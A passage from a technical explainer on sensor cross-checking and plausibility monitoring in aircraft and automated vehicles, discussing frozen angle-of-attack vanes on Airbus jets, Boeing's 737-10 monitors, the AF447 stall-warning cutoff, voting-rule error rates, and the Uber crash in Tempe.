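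Normally, lowering the nose reduces the angle of attack, and the protection stops pushing it down. The frozen vanes could not measure the change, so the measured angle stayed at 4.5 degrees and the nose kept dropping. The aircraft also gained speed as it descended, which lowered the limit further. The aircraft was soon losing 4,000 feet a minute.

The pilots could resist this, but only partly. When the protection is active, the stick's position selects an angle of attack, from the protection limit with the stick released to a somewhat higher maximum with it fully back. To fly level, the crew had to hold the stick at the position that selected the frozen value. After the aircraft had descended about 4,000 feet and levelled off at 27,000 feet, this took a constant pull of about two-thirds of the stick's travel. At a higher Mach number, the maximum could fall below the frozen value. Airbus later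 warned operators that even a full pull might then not stop the nose from dropping.

The computers rejected vane 3, the only correct one, about a minute after the nose began to drop, when its reading had moved far enough from the other two. The rejection did not cause the dive, which had already begun, and even before it the computers were not using vane 3 to calculate the angle. Like the A330, the A321 uses channels 1 and 2 for as long as both pass the comparison. Taking the median of all three would have helped little, because two vanes were stuck at 4.2 and 4.6 degrees and the median must lie between them.

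The technicians advising the crew by text message also suspected vane 3 at first. A fault message had named that vane, and they suggested switching off its air data unit if necessary. The crew did so, saw no change and turned it back on. After looking at the three angles, the technicians realised that vanes 1 and 2 might have frozen, and the crew switched off unit 2. The computers had already rejected unit 3, so the aircraft changed to alternate law, and the protection stopped after the crew had been pulling on the stick for almost an hour.

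### The opposite result off Perpignan

Two vanes had frozen at almost the same angle on an A320 that crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan on 27 November 2008, killing all seven people on board. The Flight Safety Foundation, citing the French investigators' report, traces the ice to a rinse three days earlier. Workers had washed off dust with high-pressure water, probably without properly taping over the gaps around the vanes, and water got into at least two of the sensors. The vanes are heated but the inside of the sensor bodies is not, so the water froze at about 32,000 feet, and vanes 1 and 2 stuck at 4.2 and 3.7 degrees.

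The flight was to check the aircraft before it went back to its owner at the end of a lease. One test was to slow down until the stall protection took effect. The Airbus manual sets a minimum height of 10,000 feet for this test, but the crew began it at about 4,000. The captain pulled the stick all the way back and waited for the protection to stop the angle of attack from rising.

The automatic protection never activated, because at low speed its limit is well above 4 degrees and the frozen readings could not reach it. The aircraft slowed to 99 knots with its nose 18.6 degrees up, and then vane 3, which could still move, set off the stall warning. The captain added thrust, but the trim had by then moved fully nose-up, and he could not counter the combined effect with the stick. The recording ended 62 seconds after the warning began.

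A frozen reading of a little over 4 degrees caused a false intervention at high speed and a missed one at low speed. Boeing could bias the MCAS logic in a safe direction, but this is difficult for the Airbus protection because it has to guard against both errors. A rule that favoured low readings would make a dive like the one near Pamplona less likely, but would also make the protection slower to act in a real stall.

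The stall warning worked because it uses a different rule, 1-out-of-3, under which any one of the three vanes can trigger it. This suits a warning because a false warning leaves the pilots in control, unlike a false command, which moves the aircraft. But a single bad channel can then produce false stall warnings, as happened on Qantas 72, and pilots may learn to discount them.

### Three airspeeds wrong at different times

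Airspeed measurements can also fail together. An airliner measures its speed with pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that capture the pressure of the oncoming air. The air data unit calculates the speed from the difference between this pressure and that of the surrounding air. If water blocks a probe completely, the pressure inside stays constant. The indicated speed then becomes too high in a climb, because the outside pressure falls, and too low in a descent.

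On 12 September 2015, an A320 took off from Perth in rain with blocked drain holes in all three probes. The ATSB found that water obstructed the probes at different times, so each of the three airspeeds was wrong at some point. The computers rejected channel 3 during the take-off run. In the climb, channel 1 began to read too high, eventually by up to 60 knots. The two remaining channels now disagreed, and there was no third channel left to compare them with. The automatic thrust and the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls changed to alternate law.

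The outcome was better than the one near Pamplona, although more sensors had failed. The wrong airspeeds differed, so they did not form a majority. The computers detected the disagreement and handed control to the pilots without making any false correction.

The flight also showed a drawback of rejecting a channel permanently. During the descent, channel 1 read up to 60 knots too low while channel 3 was correct again. The computers could not go back to channel 3, but the captain switched his own display to it and got a good reading. Pilots may also not notice that a channel is failing when voting works well. The computers had rejected channel 3 on three flights in the preceding days, and none of those crews had reported an airspeed problem in the air.

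The crew then misread the fault. The alert for disagreeing air data covers both airspeed and angle of attack, and higher-priority engine alerts had pushed it off the screen. By the time the pilots reached it, about eight minutes later, the airspeeds agreed again. According to the checklist, the problem therefore had to be the angle of attack, and false stall warnings were possible. On the approach, at about 2,500 feet, a genuine stall warning sounded for six seconds, and the captain repeatedly called "disregard". A gust had probably pushed one vane past the threshold. The aircraft had not stalled, and it landed safely.

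Mechanics had cleaned the three probes on different dates that year, the captain's only six days before the flight, so a single cleaning error could not have blocked them all. The ATSB could not establish what had blocked the holes. The aircraft often flew to mining airports, and the probe manufacturer later found red clay in two of the probes, but by then the aircraft had been back in service for weeks.

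Ice is a more common cause. Ice crystals at high altitude blocked the probes of Air France flight 447, which crashed in June 2009, and probably blocked two of an A330's three probes near Guam that October. On an A320 climbing out of Nuremberg in 2007, all three airspeed indicators malfunctioned just after a loud bang, probably from a sheet of ice breaking off the nose. A wasp's nest blocked only one of the three probes on an A330 at Brisbane in 2013.

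### How improbable is a double failure?

Airbus had foreseen the type of failure that occurred near Pamplona. Its assessments of the A320 and the A330 included the case in which two air data units give similar wrong angles at the same time and the computers reject the correct one. For the A330, Airbus used the unit manufacturers' failure analyses to calculate that this would happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Under the certification guidance, a failure that rare is "extremely improbable", meaning that designers need not treat it as possible.

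The figure is believable for unrelated faults inside the units. Investigators knew of only three faults of the Qantas type in 128 million hours of unit operation. For a wrong majority to form, two units would have to develop such a fault on the same flight, and their errors would have to match closely enough that the computers didn't detect a disagreement.

Ice removes both safeguards. Vanes that get wet together can freeze together, which makes a double failure far more likely than if the vanes failed independently. They also freeze in nearly the same airflow, so their readings match. The two vanes on the A321 stopped within about a minute of each other and 0.4 degrees apart.

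The accident record also contradicts the estimate. At one event per billion flight hours, two cases like Perpignan and Pamplona would be expected in about two billion hours. No airliner family has flown close to that; the 737 record that KNKT used covered about 240 million hours. Two events are too few to give a reliable rate, and one of them began with a maintenance error. But a calculation that leaves out maintenance errors and weather cannot show that a double failure is extremely improbable.

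Airbus told the ATSB that dirt picked up on the ground temporarily blocks several pitot probes at once at a rate classed as "remote", between once every 100,000 and once every 10 million flight hours. That is at least a hundred times more frequent than the limit for "extremely improbable". Pitot probes differ from vanes, and these blockages need not produce matching errors, but the figures show how often sensors on the same fuselage can fail together.

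### What changed afterwards

Regulators responded to the A321 incident partly by requiring changes to the sensors. They had already ordered airlines to replace the conical mounting plates of some A320-family vanes with flat ones. A later rule, summarised by the US Department of Transportation, required airlines to replace certain types of vane, inspect others and test their heating. EASA also ordered airlines to replace pitot probes of the type fitted to the A320 at Perth. That type coped better with heavy rain than its predecessor but was still vulnerable to ice crystals, so the order would not have prevented the blocked drain holes.

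After the Perth incident, Airbus began changing the A320's software so that the air data alert would appear above the engine alerts. It also decided to remove the message about false stall warnings that had misled the crew.

In December 2014, as an immediate remedy for frozen vanes, Airbus told crews to switch off two of the three air data units if the stall protection pushed the nose down without cause. EASA made this compulsory the next day. With only one unit left, the aircraft changes to alternate law and the protection stops, whichever vanes have frozen. The crew must recognise the problem themselves, because the air data alert appears only when the two channels still in use disagree, and two vanes frozen at the same angle give matching readings.

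## Plausibility checks on a single signal

A plausibility check tests each reading on its own, so it may find a fault that comparators and voters miss, such as two vanes frozen at the same angle.

### From fixed limits to calculated values

The weakest check tests only whether a reading falls within a fixed range. If the limits for an airliner's angle of attack are minus 20 and 40 degrees, the computer rejects the Ethiopian vane's reading of 74.5 degrees but accepts any wrong reading inside the limits, such as the Lion Air vane's 18 degrees.

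A rate-of-change check compares each reading with the one before. On the Turkish Airlines flight near Amsterdam, the radio altimeter reading jumped from nearly 2,000 feet to minus 8. If that jump took one second, the aircraft would have to be falling at almost 2,000 feet per second, whereas an airliner on approach descends at about 12. The designer must still set the limit far above 12 feet per second, because the altimeter measures the height above whatever is below, and crossing the edge of a 300-foot cliff changes the true height by 300 feet.

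A rate-of-change check misses errors that grow slowly and errors that are present from the start, like the Lion Air vane's offset. The check can also set a lower limit on how much the signal changes. A vane in moving air is rarely completely still, so one that reads exactly 4.2 degrees for a whole minute has probably frozen.

A stronger check uses the behaviour expected in the current phase of flight. When a pilot raises the nose at take-off, the aircraft is still moving horizontally, so raising it by 8 degrees increases the angle of attack by about 8 degrees. A vane that turns by only 1 degree is probably stuck. At high speed, the angle should be small because lift grows with the square of speed. A wing that needs an angle of 8 degrees at 150 knots, measured from the angle at which it produces no lift, needs only about 2 degrees at 300 knots. A vane that reads 21 degrees too high would then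 show 23 degrees, far too much for steady flight at that speed. The computer must infer the phase of flight from other sensors, such as airspeed probes or switches in the landing gear, and these can fail too.

The strongest check calculates the same quantity from other instruments. With the wings level and the air still, the angle of attack is the difference between where the nose points and where the aircraft is going:

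angle of attack ≈ pitch angle − climb angle

An aircraft that climbs at 2,200 feet per minute while flying at 250 knots is moving upwards at an angle of about 5 degrees. If its nose is 8 degrees above the horizon, the angle of attack is about 3 degrees, and a vane that reads 24 degrees must be wrong.

An angle of attack estimated from the aircraft's motion over the ground misses the effect of an updraught until the aircraft responds. At 250 knots, a 10-knot updraught adds about 2.3 degrees to the true angle, so the designer has to tolerate a disagreement of several degrees between the estimate and the sensor. Another method uses the relation between lift and speed to calculate the angle from the aircraft's weight and speed. On the 737, this would be partly circular, because the computers use the angle of attack to correct the airspeed.

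Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) describes a backup speed that the aircraft computes without air-pressure measurements and uses to check the measured airspeeds. New messages show the pilots whether each of the three measured speeds is reliable and which air data unit to select. This would have been useful on the A320 at Perth, where each airspeed was wrong at a different time.

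The table shows how the four checks would handle some faults in a single vane, assuming that valid readings lie between minus 20 and 40 degrees, change by no more than 20 degrees per second and stay within 5 degrees of a calculated estimate.

| Fault | Range | Rate of change | Expected behaviour | Calculated estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps from 5 to 74.5 degrees | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
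| Reads 21 degrees too high from power-up | Missed | Missed | Caught at high speed | Caught |
| Freezes at 4.2 degrees in flight | Missed | Missed without a lower limit | Missed until the angle should change | Caught once the true angle is 5 degrees away |
| Reads 3 degrees too high | Missed | Missed | Probably missed | Missed |

Small errors can pass all four checks and still cause harm. The frozen vanes near Pamplona may always have been less than 5 degrees from the true angle.

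### Boeing's enhanced angle-of-attack system

The 737-10, the longest version of the MAX, is the first to have a set of such checks on its vanes. The checks came out of the European review after the crashes. EASA found that the systems in each generation of the 737 relied more on angle-of-attack data than those in the last, although the aircraft still had only two vanes. Separate computers processed the two signals, and the design relied heavily on the crew to manage the failure of one vane. EASA and Boeing therefore agreed on an "AOA Integrity Enhancement".

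EASA first pushed for a third sensor, according to Aviation Week's *Enhanced Angle-Of-Attack System Set For 737-10 Flight Tests*. The agency let the MAX return to service after Boeing committed to a "synthetic" sensor that would draw on different sources of data. In November 2020, The Columbian's *European regulator moves to clear Boeing 737 MAX for flight* said this would probably be software that calculates the angle of attack from the aircraft's weight, speed, inertial position and GPS signal. Such a calculation would have been the strongest of the four kinds of check.

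What Boeing built seems to be closer to the expected-behaviour kind. In Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026), its engineers explain that they started from the way vanes behave in particular phases of flight. They wrote five software monitors for the air data system, and the article describes three of them:

- **Take-off:** as the nose comes up, each vane should briefly rotate to a high value.
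- **After take-off:** once the aircraft has enough speed, each vane should settle near zero.
- **Bird strike:** a vane that a bird has hit can swing to a very high value and lose the electric current that keeps it free of ice.

The heater current used in the bird-strike monitor is useful evidence because it does not depend on the angle signal. A high angle reading alone could mean a stall, but a stall does not cut off the heater current.

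If a vane fails one of these tests, the software either blocks its data from other systems or replaces the data with a default value. The default keeps a wildly wrong angle from distorting other calculations, such as the correction to airspeed. An "AOA FAIL" message on the pilots' main displays also shows whether the left or right vane failed, so the pilots do not have to work through a long checklist to find the fault.

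In Boeing's description, this system checks the aircraft's two existing vanes and replaces a rejected reading with a default value, not a new estimate of the angle. The aircraft has no third vane, but reports often call the system a third sensor or a third source of data. Its name in American law, "synthetic enhanced angle of attack system", also suggests a third value. *Boeing Jump-Starts 737 MAX Angle-Of-Attack System Retrofits* (Broderick, 2023) calls it a third source of data but also describes five software monitors that track the two vanes. One of the two undescribed monitors may use a calculated angle internally.

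The monitors can do much of what a third vane would do. The split vane monitor detects a disagreement between the two readings, and the new monitors can often identify which one to discard. A third vane would be better at showing which vane has a modest error, such as 7 degrees from a bent vane, because that error might pass every test of expected behaviour. The new monitors are better when both vanes fail in the same way, because they test each vane separately.

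Boeing also added switches that let pilots turn off a false stall warning, which largely settles the regulators' dispute over circuit breakers. Canada's regulator had required a switch because the warning's constant noise and shaking made it harder to keep flying safely. Boeing's engineers see the switches as a backup in case the monitors miss a fault.

### Testing the monitors on past failures

Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records from the MAX and the previous 737 generation for failures of the angle-of-attack sensors. According to Boeing, at least one of the new monitors would have detected each failure they found. Its test pilots also simulated faults during flights, and the monitors gave the correct indications.

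This is good evidence that the monitors cover the ways 737 vanes usually fail, because real failures include combinations an engineer might not think of, and records from airline service contain ordinary weather, maintenance and wear. The evidence would be stronger if Boeing had designed the monitors without looking at these failures. A perfect score is less surprising if the engineers used the same records to choose the tests and their limits.

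The number of failures also matters, and Boeing does not give it. It may be fairly small, since vanes seldom fail. If the records contained 30 failures, a set of monitors that misses one failure in ten would still catch all 30 about 4 percent of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). Catching all 30 is therefore weak evidence against a miss rate of 10 percent, and much weaker evidence against one of 2 percent.

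A search of past records cannot find a type of failure that has not happened yet. Before Qantas flight 72, a similar search of A330 records would probably have found nothing like two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. Engineers can also miss a failure that left little trace in the data, such as a small offset, and the monitors might miss it for the same reason.

Boeing's published result covers only the failures, but engineers could use the same records to estimate how often the monitors reject a good vane, because nearly all of those flights had working vanes. If they ran the monitors on three million such flights without one false rejection, the true rate would very probably be below one in a million flights.

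### Certification and deadlines

The FAA certified the 737-10 on 20 October 2026, which triggered two deadlines for the whole MAX fleet, described in FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025). One year after the certification, in October 2027, the agency may no longer issue a first airworthiness certificate to any MAX whose design lacks the enhanced system and a means of shutting off stall and overspeed warnings, or their equivalents. After three years, in October 2029, nobody may operate a MAX without them. Ryan (2026) confirms both dates in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*.

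The retrofit needs a fair amount of new wiring in the cockpit and the electronics bay. Boeing began installing that wiring on new aircraft in 2022, so later aircraft need less work.

The system has no record in airline service yet. In early December 2026, Canada's regulator expected to approve the 737-10 within weeks, which would allow the first delivery, to the airline WestJet (Johnsson and Slutsken, 2026, *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10*).

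### Rejecting a true reading

The main danger of a plausibility check is that it can reject a reading that is unusual but true. Suppose faulty vanes produce an angle-of-attack reading above 30 degrees once in a million flight hours, and airliners really reach such an angle once in 100 million. About 99 of every 100 such readings are then false, so a rule that rejects them all is nearly always right. But the rule also rejects the true reading from an aircraft in a deep stall, when the crew most need the stall warning.

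Air France flight 447, an A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilot flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and stalled. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and then stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled and falling. All 228 people on board died.

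The stall warning stopped because of a plausibility rule. According to ATC Network's *Initial accident investigation report on the Airbus A330-203 flight AF 447*, a reprint of a note by the French investigators, the aircraft's systems treat the angle-of-attack values as invalid and ignore them when the measured speeds are below 60 knots. This makes sense on the ground because a vane needs a steady flow of air to line up with. On a parked or slowly taxiing aircraft, the wind can turn the vane to any angle, so without such a rule the stall warning could sound at the gate.

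In the air, the rule depended on an airspeed measurement that the stall had distorted. The two recorded airspeeds had come back into agreement before the warning stopped, so ice was probably no longer causing the low readings. But the angle of attack had become so steep that air struck the forward-facing probes from below, and they measured too little pressure. The measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the computers discarded correct angle-of-attack readings from the vanes.

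When the pilot flying pushed the nose down, the correct response to a stall, the angle of attack decreased, the measured speed rose above the limit and the stall warning started again. A pilot who trusted the warning could have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the stall.

It is hard to establish how much this contributed to the crash. The crew had not responded effectively during the 54 seconds when the warning worked, and neither pilot mentioned it aloud. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that the pilots had no direct display of the angle of attack, and that within a minute of the autopilot disconnecting they no longer understood the situation. A continuous warning might not have saved them, but it would have removed a false cue while they were trying different control movements.

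The investigators recommended a review of how the stall warning works at very low measured speeds. Owain Glyndwr and DozyWannabe (2012) discuss the recommendation on a pilots' forum. They cite a European certification rule that requires a stall warning, once it starts, to continue until the angle of attack falls back to about the value at which the warning began. That would rule out a cut-off based on speed. Airbus has since offered software for the A320 family that keeps the warning active in flight at any speed.

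To suppress false warnings on the ground, a designer can use better evidence that the aircraft is on the ground, such as the landing gear switches. An altitude of 35,000 feet also rules out a parked aircraft, whatever the airspeed probes measure. More generally, a check is risky if the danger it guards against can also make its reference measurement wrong.

The suitability of a plausibility check also depends on what happens when it rejects a correct reading. If a true high angle of attack is rejected, MCAS fails to intervene and the pilots are left with a lighter control column. For a stall warning, the same rejection can leave them with no warning at all. The same test with the same limits may therefore suit one function but not the other. On the 737-10, the right vane should still trigger a stall warning if the left vane is rejected, but on Air France 447 the speed rule removed all the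 angle-of-attack readings at once.

### Corruption after the sensor

A plausibility check at the sensor cannot catch an error that arises later in the signal chain. On Qantas flight 72, the false values arose in the air data unit, not in the vane. In a more recent case, the fault may have occurred even further along the chain, in a computer that moves the control surfaces.

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose suddenly dropped. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* reports that the movement lasted four to five seconds. The autopilot stayed on and corrected it. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) preliminary findings, as reproduced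 by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website. The crew diverted to Tampa.

The elevator aileron computers (ELACs) turn commands from the pilots or the autopilot into movements of the control surfaces. The aircraft has two, and according to the BEA page, the drop probably happened while control was switching between them. On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls.

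In a single event upset, a high-energy particle from the sun or deep space hits a memory cell or processor and changes a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. If a computer stores an angle of 4 degrees as the binary number 00000100, a change to the third digit gives 00100100, which is 36. The vane's reading was correct when it arrived, so a check made then would have passed it.

Airlines had to replace the affected software, version L104, before the next passenger flight. The order temporarily grounded about half of the world's A320-family fleet, according to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update designed to protect against in-flight loss*. Most aircraft only needed to return to the previous version, L103+, and by 1 December fewer than 100 were still grounded, according to SIDC's *Single event upset*.

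Airbus designed L104 to improve safety by keeping more of the flight-control protections available after failures and limiting how far pilots could raise the nose in alternate law. L104 also added a plausibility check for abnormally low airspeed at lift-off, and a change meant to stop the computers from rejecting two inertial units when the aircraft oscillated sideways during take-off or landing. No published source links any of these functions to the JetBlue event, but airlines lost all of them when they went back to the older software.

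The problem depended on the software as well as on radiation. The alert that AeroMorning quotes applied to one type of ELAC hardware running L104, and the same hardware was not affected when it ran earlier software. Since the radiation and the hardware were the same, the difference must lie in how well the software tolerated a corrupted value. The NTSB's preliminary findings also mention a concern with the software's design as a possible contributing factor.

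In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026), a software safety engineer, suspects that L104 added a function that the other channels did not cross-check, and that the software did not have enough protection of its own. Daniels acknowledges that this is an informed guess, since Airbus had released no further details.

The cause is still unsettled. In July 2026, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* kept the ban on L104 but called the malfunction only a "possible contributing factor". The NTSB is still investigating and has brought in an adviser from Northrop Grumman LITEF. Northrop Grumman makes air data and inertial units for the A320, so the investigators may not have ruled out a fault in the data that reached the ELAC. Three passengers are suing JetBlue, Airbus and Thales, which made the computer. They allege that JetBlue already knew of a recurring autopilot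 fault involving the ELACs, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*.

The regulators acted on a credible suspicion without waiting for a proven cause. This was justified because EASA's worst case was an elevator movement violent enough to overload the aircraft's structure, and a safe older version was readily available.

Many airliner computers defend against this kind of corruption with memory that detects and corrects changed digits, but this does not cover values inside the processor. The main protection is to have several computers do the same calculation and vote on the result, since one particle will normally upset only one of them. Designers can also protect a value within a single computer. On the A380's landing gear system, Daniels and colleagues kept three copies of every critical value, one with all its digits reversed. If a particle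 changed one copy, the software could detect the mismatch and restore the value from the other two.

Designers can also repeat the plausibility check just before the computer uses the value, or apply it to the resulting command. A stored angle that jumps from 4 to 36 degrees between two steps of a calculation would fail the same rate-of-change check as a jump caused by a faulty vane. A check on the final command covers more of the chain because it can catch errors from the sensor, the memory or the calculation. However, it has to allow the large, sudden movements that a pilot may need in an emergency.

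## What cross-checking costs in missed and late interventions

The number of necessary interventions that a cross-check blocks or delays depends on the voting rule, how often the channels fail together, and how long the system waits for confirmation.

### Error rates of four rules

Suppose each channel gives a yes or a no whenever the system decides whether to intervene. A channel misses a real danger with probability 0.05 and raises a false alarm with probability 0.001 when there is no danger. Assume for now that the channels err independently.

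Suppose two channels each detect a real danger with probability 0.95 and raise a false alarm with probability 0.001, independently of each other. If both must agree, the system responds to a real danger with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so it misses 9.75 percent of dangers. It intervenes falsely with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. If either channel is enough, the system misses only 0.25 percent of dangers (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025), but a false alarm from either one triggers an intervention.

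A 2-out-of-3 rule misses a danger when at least two channels miss it. Any of three pairs can miss while the remaining channel detects, or all three can miss:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

For any M-out-of-N rule, the probability of intervening is the sum of C(N,k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ for every k from M to N. C(N,k) is the number of ways to choose k channels out of N, and p is the probability that a single channel reports danger, which is 0.95 when there is danger and 0.001 when there is none. With p = 0.001, the probability of a false intervention under a two-out-of-three rule is about three in a million.

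| Rule | Dangers missed | False interventions per million decisions without danger |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 5% | 1,000 |
| Both of two | 9.75% | 1 |
| Either of two | 0.25% | 1,999 |
| 2-out-of-3 | 0.725% | 3 |

With two channels, a designer can greatly reduce one kind of error but roughly doubles the other. A third channel removes most of this tradeoff, because the 2-out-of-3 rule makes far fewer errors of both kinds than a single channel.

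Many nuclear reactors use four channels instead of three to measure a quantity such as coolant pressure, and the protection system shuts the reactor down when any two of them indicate danger. With the error rates used here, this 2-out-of-4 rule would miss 0.05 percent of dangers and intervene falsely six times per million decisions. Its main practical advantage is that technicians can take one channel out of service for testing and still have a 2-out-of-3 system. With only three channels, testing one would leave two, and the system would either miss many dangers by requiring both to agree or cause many false shutdowns by acting on either one.

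### When the errors have a shared cause

Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's false alarms come from a cause that affects both channels. Each channel still raises 1,000 false alarms per million decisions, but 100 of them coincide with a false alarm in the other channel, so a rule that requires both channels to agree cannot stop them. Chance coincidences among the remaining 900 add only 0.81 per million decisions (0.0009² × 1,000,000).

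The total is about 101 false interventions per million, but the designer expected one because they assumed the channels were independent. Requiring both channels to agree cuts false interventions by a factor of ten instead of a thousand. A third channel exposed to the same cause does not help, because the 2-out-of-3 rule still lets through about 102 per million.

Reliability engineers call the fraction of failures that share a cause the beta factor. Even a beta factor of 1 percent would give about 11 false interventions per million, so a small error in estimating it matters more than a large error in estimating how often a single sensor fails. Better sensors of the same kind help little if the shared cause remains.

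Shared misses have the opposite effect on the both-of-two rule. This rule fails whenever at least one channel misses the danger, and the probability of that is

0.05 + 0.05 − (probability that both miss)

When both channels must detect a danger before the system intervenes, the system misses fewer dangers if the channels tend to miss the same ones. It misses 9.75 percent if the channels are independent, 9.3 percent if a tenth of the misses have a shared cause, and 5 percent, the same as a single channel, if all of them do. Shared misses make the either-of-two rule worse, because it relies on one channel detecting what the other missed. Its miss rate rises from 0.25 to 0.7 percent when a tenth of the misses are shared.

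In both cases, shared errors make two channels behave more like one. The extreme case is two vanes frozen by the same ice, as on the Airbus flights near Pamplona and Perpignan. A designer who wrongly assumes independence will greatly overestimate how many false interventions a second channel prevents and slightly overestimate how many misses it causes.

### Choosing a rule from the base rate and the costs

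The best rule depends on how often danger occurs (the base rate) and how much harm each error does. If danger is present in a fraction p of decisions, the expected cost per decision is

p × (probability of a miss) × (cost of a miss) + (1 − p) × (probability of a false intervention) × (cost of a false intervention)

Suppose a missed intervention does 1,000 times as much harm as a false one. The table shows the expected harm per million decisions at two base rates, counting the harm of one false intervention as 1 and assuming the channels are independent.

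| Rule | Cost with 10 dangers per million decisions | Cost with 100 dangers per million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1,500 | 6,000 |
| Both of two | 976 | 9,751 |
| Either of two | 2,024 | 2,249 |
| 2-out-of-3 | 75 | 728 |

With two channels, requiring both to detect danger is better only below about 21 dangers per million decisions. At the higher base rate, it is the worst choice in the table. The 2-out-of-3 rule is best at both base rates, before counting the price of the third sensor. Its lead shrinks when errors share a cause. If a tenth of all errors do, its cost at the lower base rate rises from 75 to about 210.

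The base rate also determines how likely an alarm is to be true. With 10 dangers per million decisions, a single channel raises between 9 and 10 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, so about 99 percent of its alarms are false even though it is wrong in only one of every thousand safe decisions. If both channels must agree, there are about nine true alarms for each false one.

These calculations need a figure for the relative harm, which may be hard to agree on. The choice was easier for MCAS because the relative harm and the base rate both favour requiring both vanes to agree.

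### Weighting the votes

An M-out-of-N rule counts every channel equally, which wastes information if some are better than others. *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* (Chair and Varshney, 1986) derives the best way to combine yes-or-no decisions from independent channels of unequal quality.

Each vote multiplies the odds of danger by a factor that depends on the channel's error rates. For one of the channels described so far, a yes multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.001 = 950, because a yes is 950 times as likely when there is danger as when there is none. A no multiplies them by 0.05 / 0.999, or about 0.05. Chair and Varshney add the logarithms of these factors, which is equivalent to multiplying the factors and makes the rule a weighted vote. Their version minimises the total probability of error. If the two kinds of error have unequal costs, the designer need only change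 the threshold so that the system intervenes when the odds of danger exceed the cost of a false intervention divided by the cost of a miss.

In the example with 10 dangers per million, the odds start at about 1 to 100,000 and the threshold is 1 to 1,000, so the votes must raise the odds at least a hundredfold. One yes and one no raise them only 47.5 times, so the system does not intervene. With 100 dangers per million, a tenfold increase is enough, and the same two votes trigger an intervention. The formula gives the both-of-two rule at the lower base rate and the either-of-two rule at the higher one, as in the table.

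Weighting the votes helps when the channels differ in accuracy. Suppose channel A detects 99 percent of dangers with a false-alarm probability of 0.0001, while B and C each detect 80 percent with a false-alarm probability of 0.02. At the lower base rate, a yes from A outweighs a no from both B and C, since the three votes together raise the odds of danger by a factor of about 412. If B and C vote yes and A votes no, the odds rise only by a factor of 16. A simple majority would wrongly intervene in the second case and not in the first. It would miss 4.3 percent of dangers and intervene falsely about 404 times per million, whereas the weighted vote misses 1 percent and intervenes falsely 100 times per million.

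In this example, however, the weighted vote always follows A's reading, so the "optimal" system depends on a single sensor. This works while A keeps to its usual error rates, but if A sticks at yes, as a miscalibrated vane can, B and C cannot overrule it. Aviation's single-failure rule would exclude such a design where a false intervention could be catastrophic. A designer can limit the weight of any one channel, which loses some accuracy in normal operation but prevents a broken sensor from deciding the vote alone. The method also assumes independent errors and well-measured error rates, and both are hard to establish when failures are rare.

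### What a delay costs

A persistence time works like a vote among successive readings from one sensor. It gives little protection against a lasting fault, because those readings share nearly all their causes of error. Unlike a second sensor, it also delays every justified intervention.

A car travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and braking at 8 m/s² needs v²/2a = 25²/16, or 39 metres, to stop. Suppose the system detects an obstacle exactly 39 metres ahead. If it brakes at once, the car just stops in time. If it spends half a second confirming the detection, the car first covers 12.5 metres at full speed and has 26.6 metres left for braking. Its speed at the obstacle is then

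√(25² − 2 × 8 × 26.6) ≈ 14 m/s

That is about 51 km/h. The impact speed in this situation is √(2 × a × v × t), where t is the delay. Because of the square root, impact speed rises fastest in the first moments of delay. A delay of a tenth of a second leads to an impact at 6.3 m/s, and a delay of one second leads to an impact at 20 m/s.

The delay would do no harm if the sensor could detect the obstacle 12.5 metres earlier. Extra range therefore allows more time for checking, while an otherwise harmless persistence time can be fatal at short range.

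A system can also begin a weaker intervention while it checks. If the car brakes at 4 m/s² during the half-second check and at 8 m/s² afterwards, it hits the obstacle at about 10 m/s instead of 14, with roughly half the energy. If the alarm turns out to be false, the car has slowed by only 2 m/s, or 7 km/h. This compromise suits actions that can be applied partially, such as braking. A defibrillator cannot deliver a partial shock while it checks, but it can often try painless pacing first.

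### One second at Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was travelling at about 44 mph (20 m/s) with an operator behind the wheel to supervise it.

Uber had programmed the car to hold back its braking for one second after it recognised an emergency, which the company called action suppression. During that second, the system was to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber did this because it was concerned that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

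The timeline below comes from the final investigation report, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detected the woman, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | The classification switched repeatedly between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle |
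| 1.5 s | The system placed an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | The system placed a bicycle fully in the car's path, with no room left to steer around it; suppression began |
| 0.2 s | Suppression ended; the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | The operator took the steering wheel |

The suppression used up 1 of the last 1.2 seconds, but the system had already lost 4.4 seconds by failing to recognise the danger. Each time the software changed its classification of the object, it discarded the object's previous positions, so it could not determine that the object was crossing the road. The design also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

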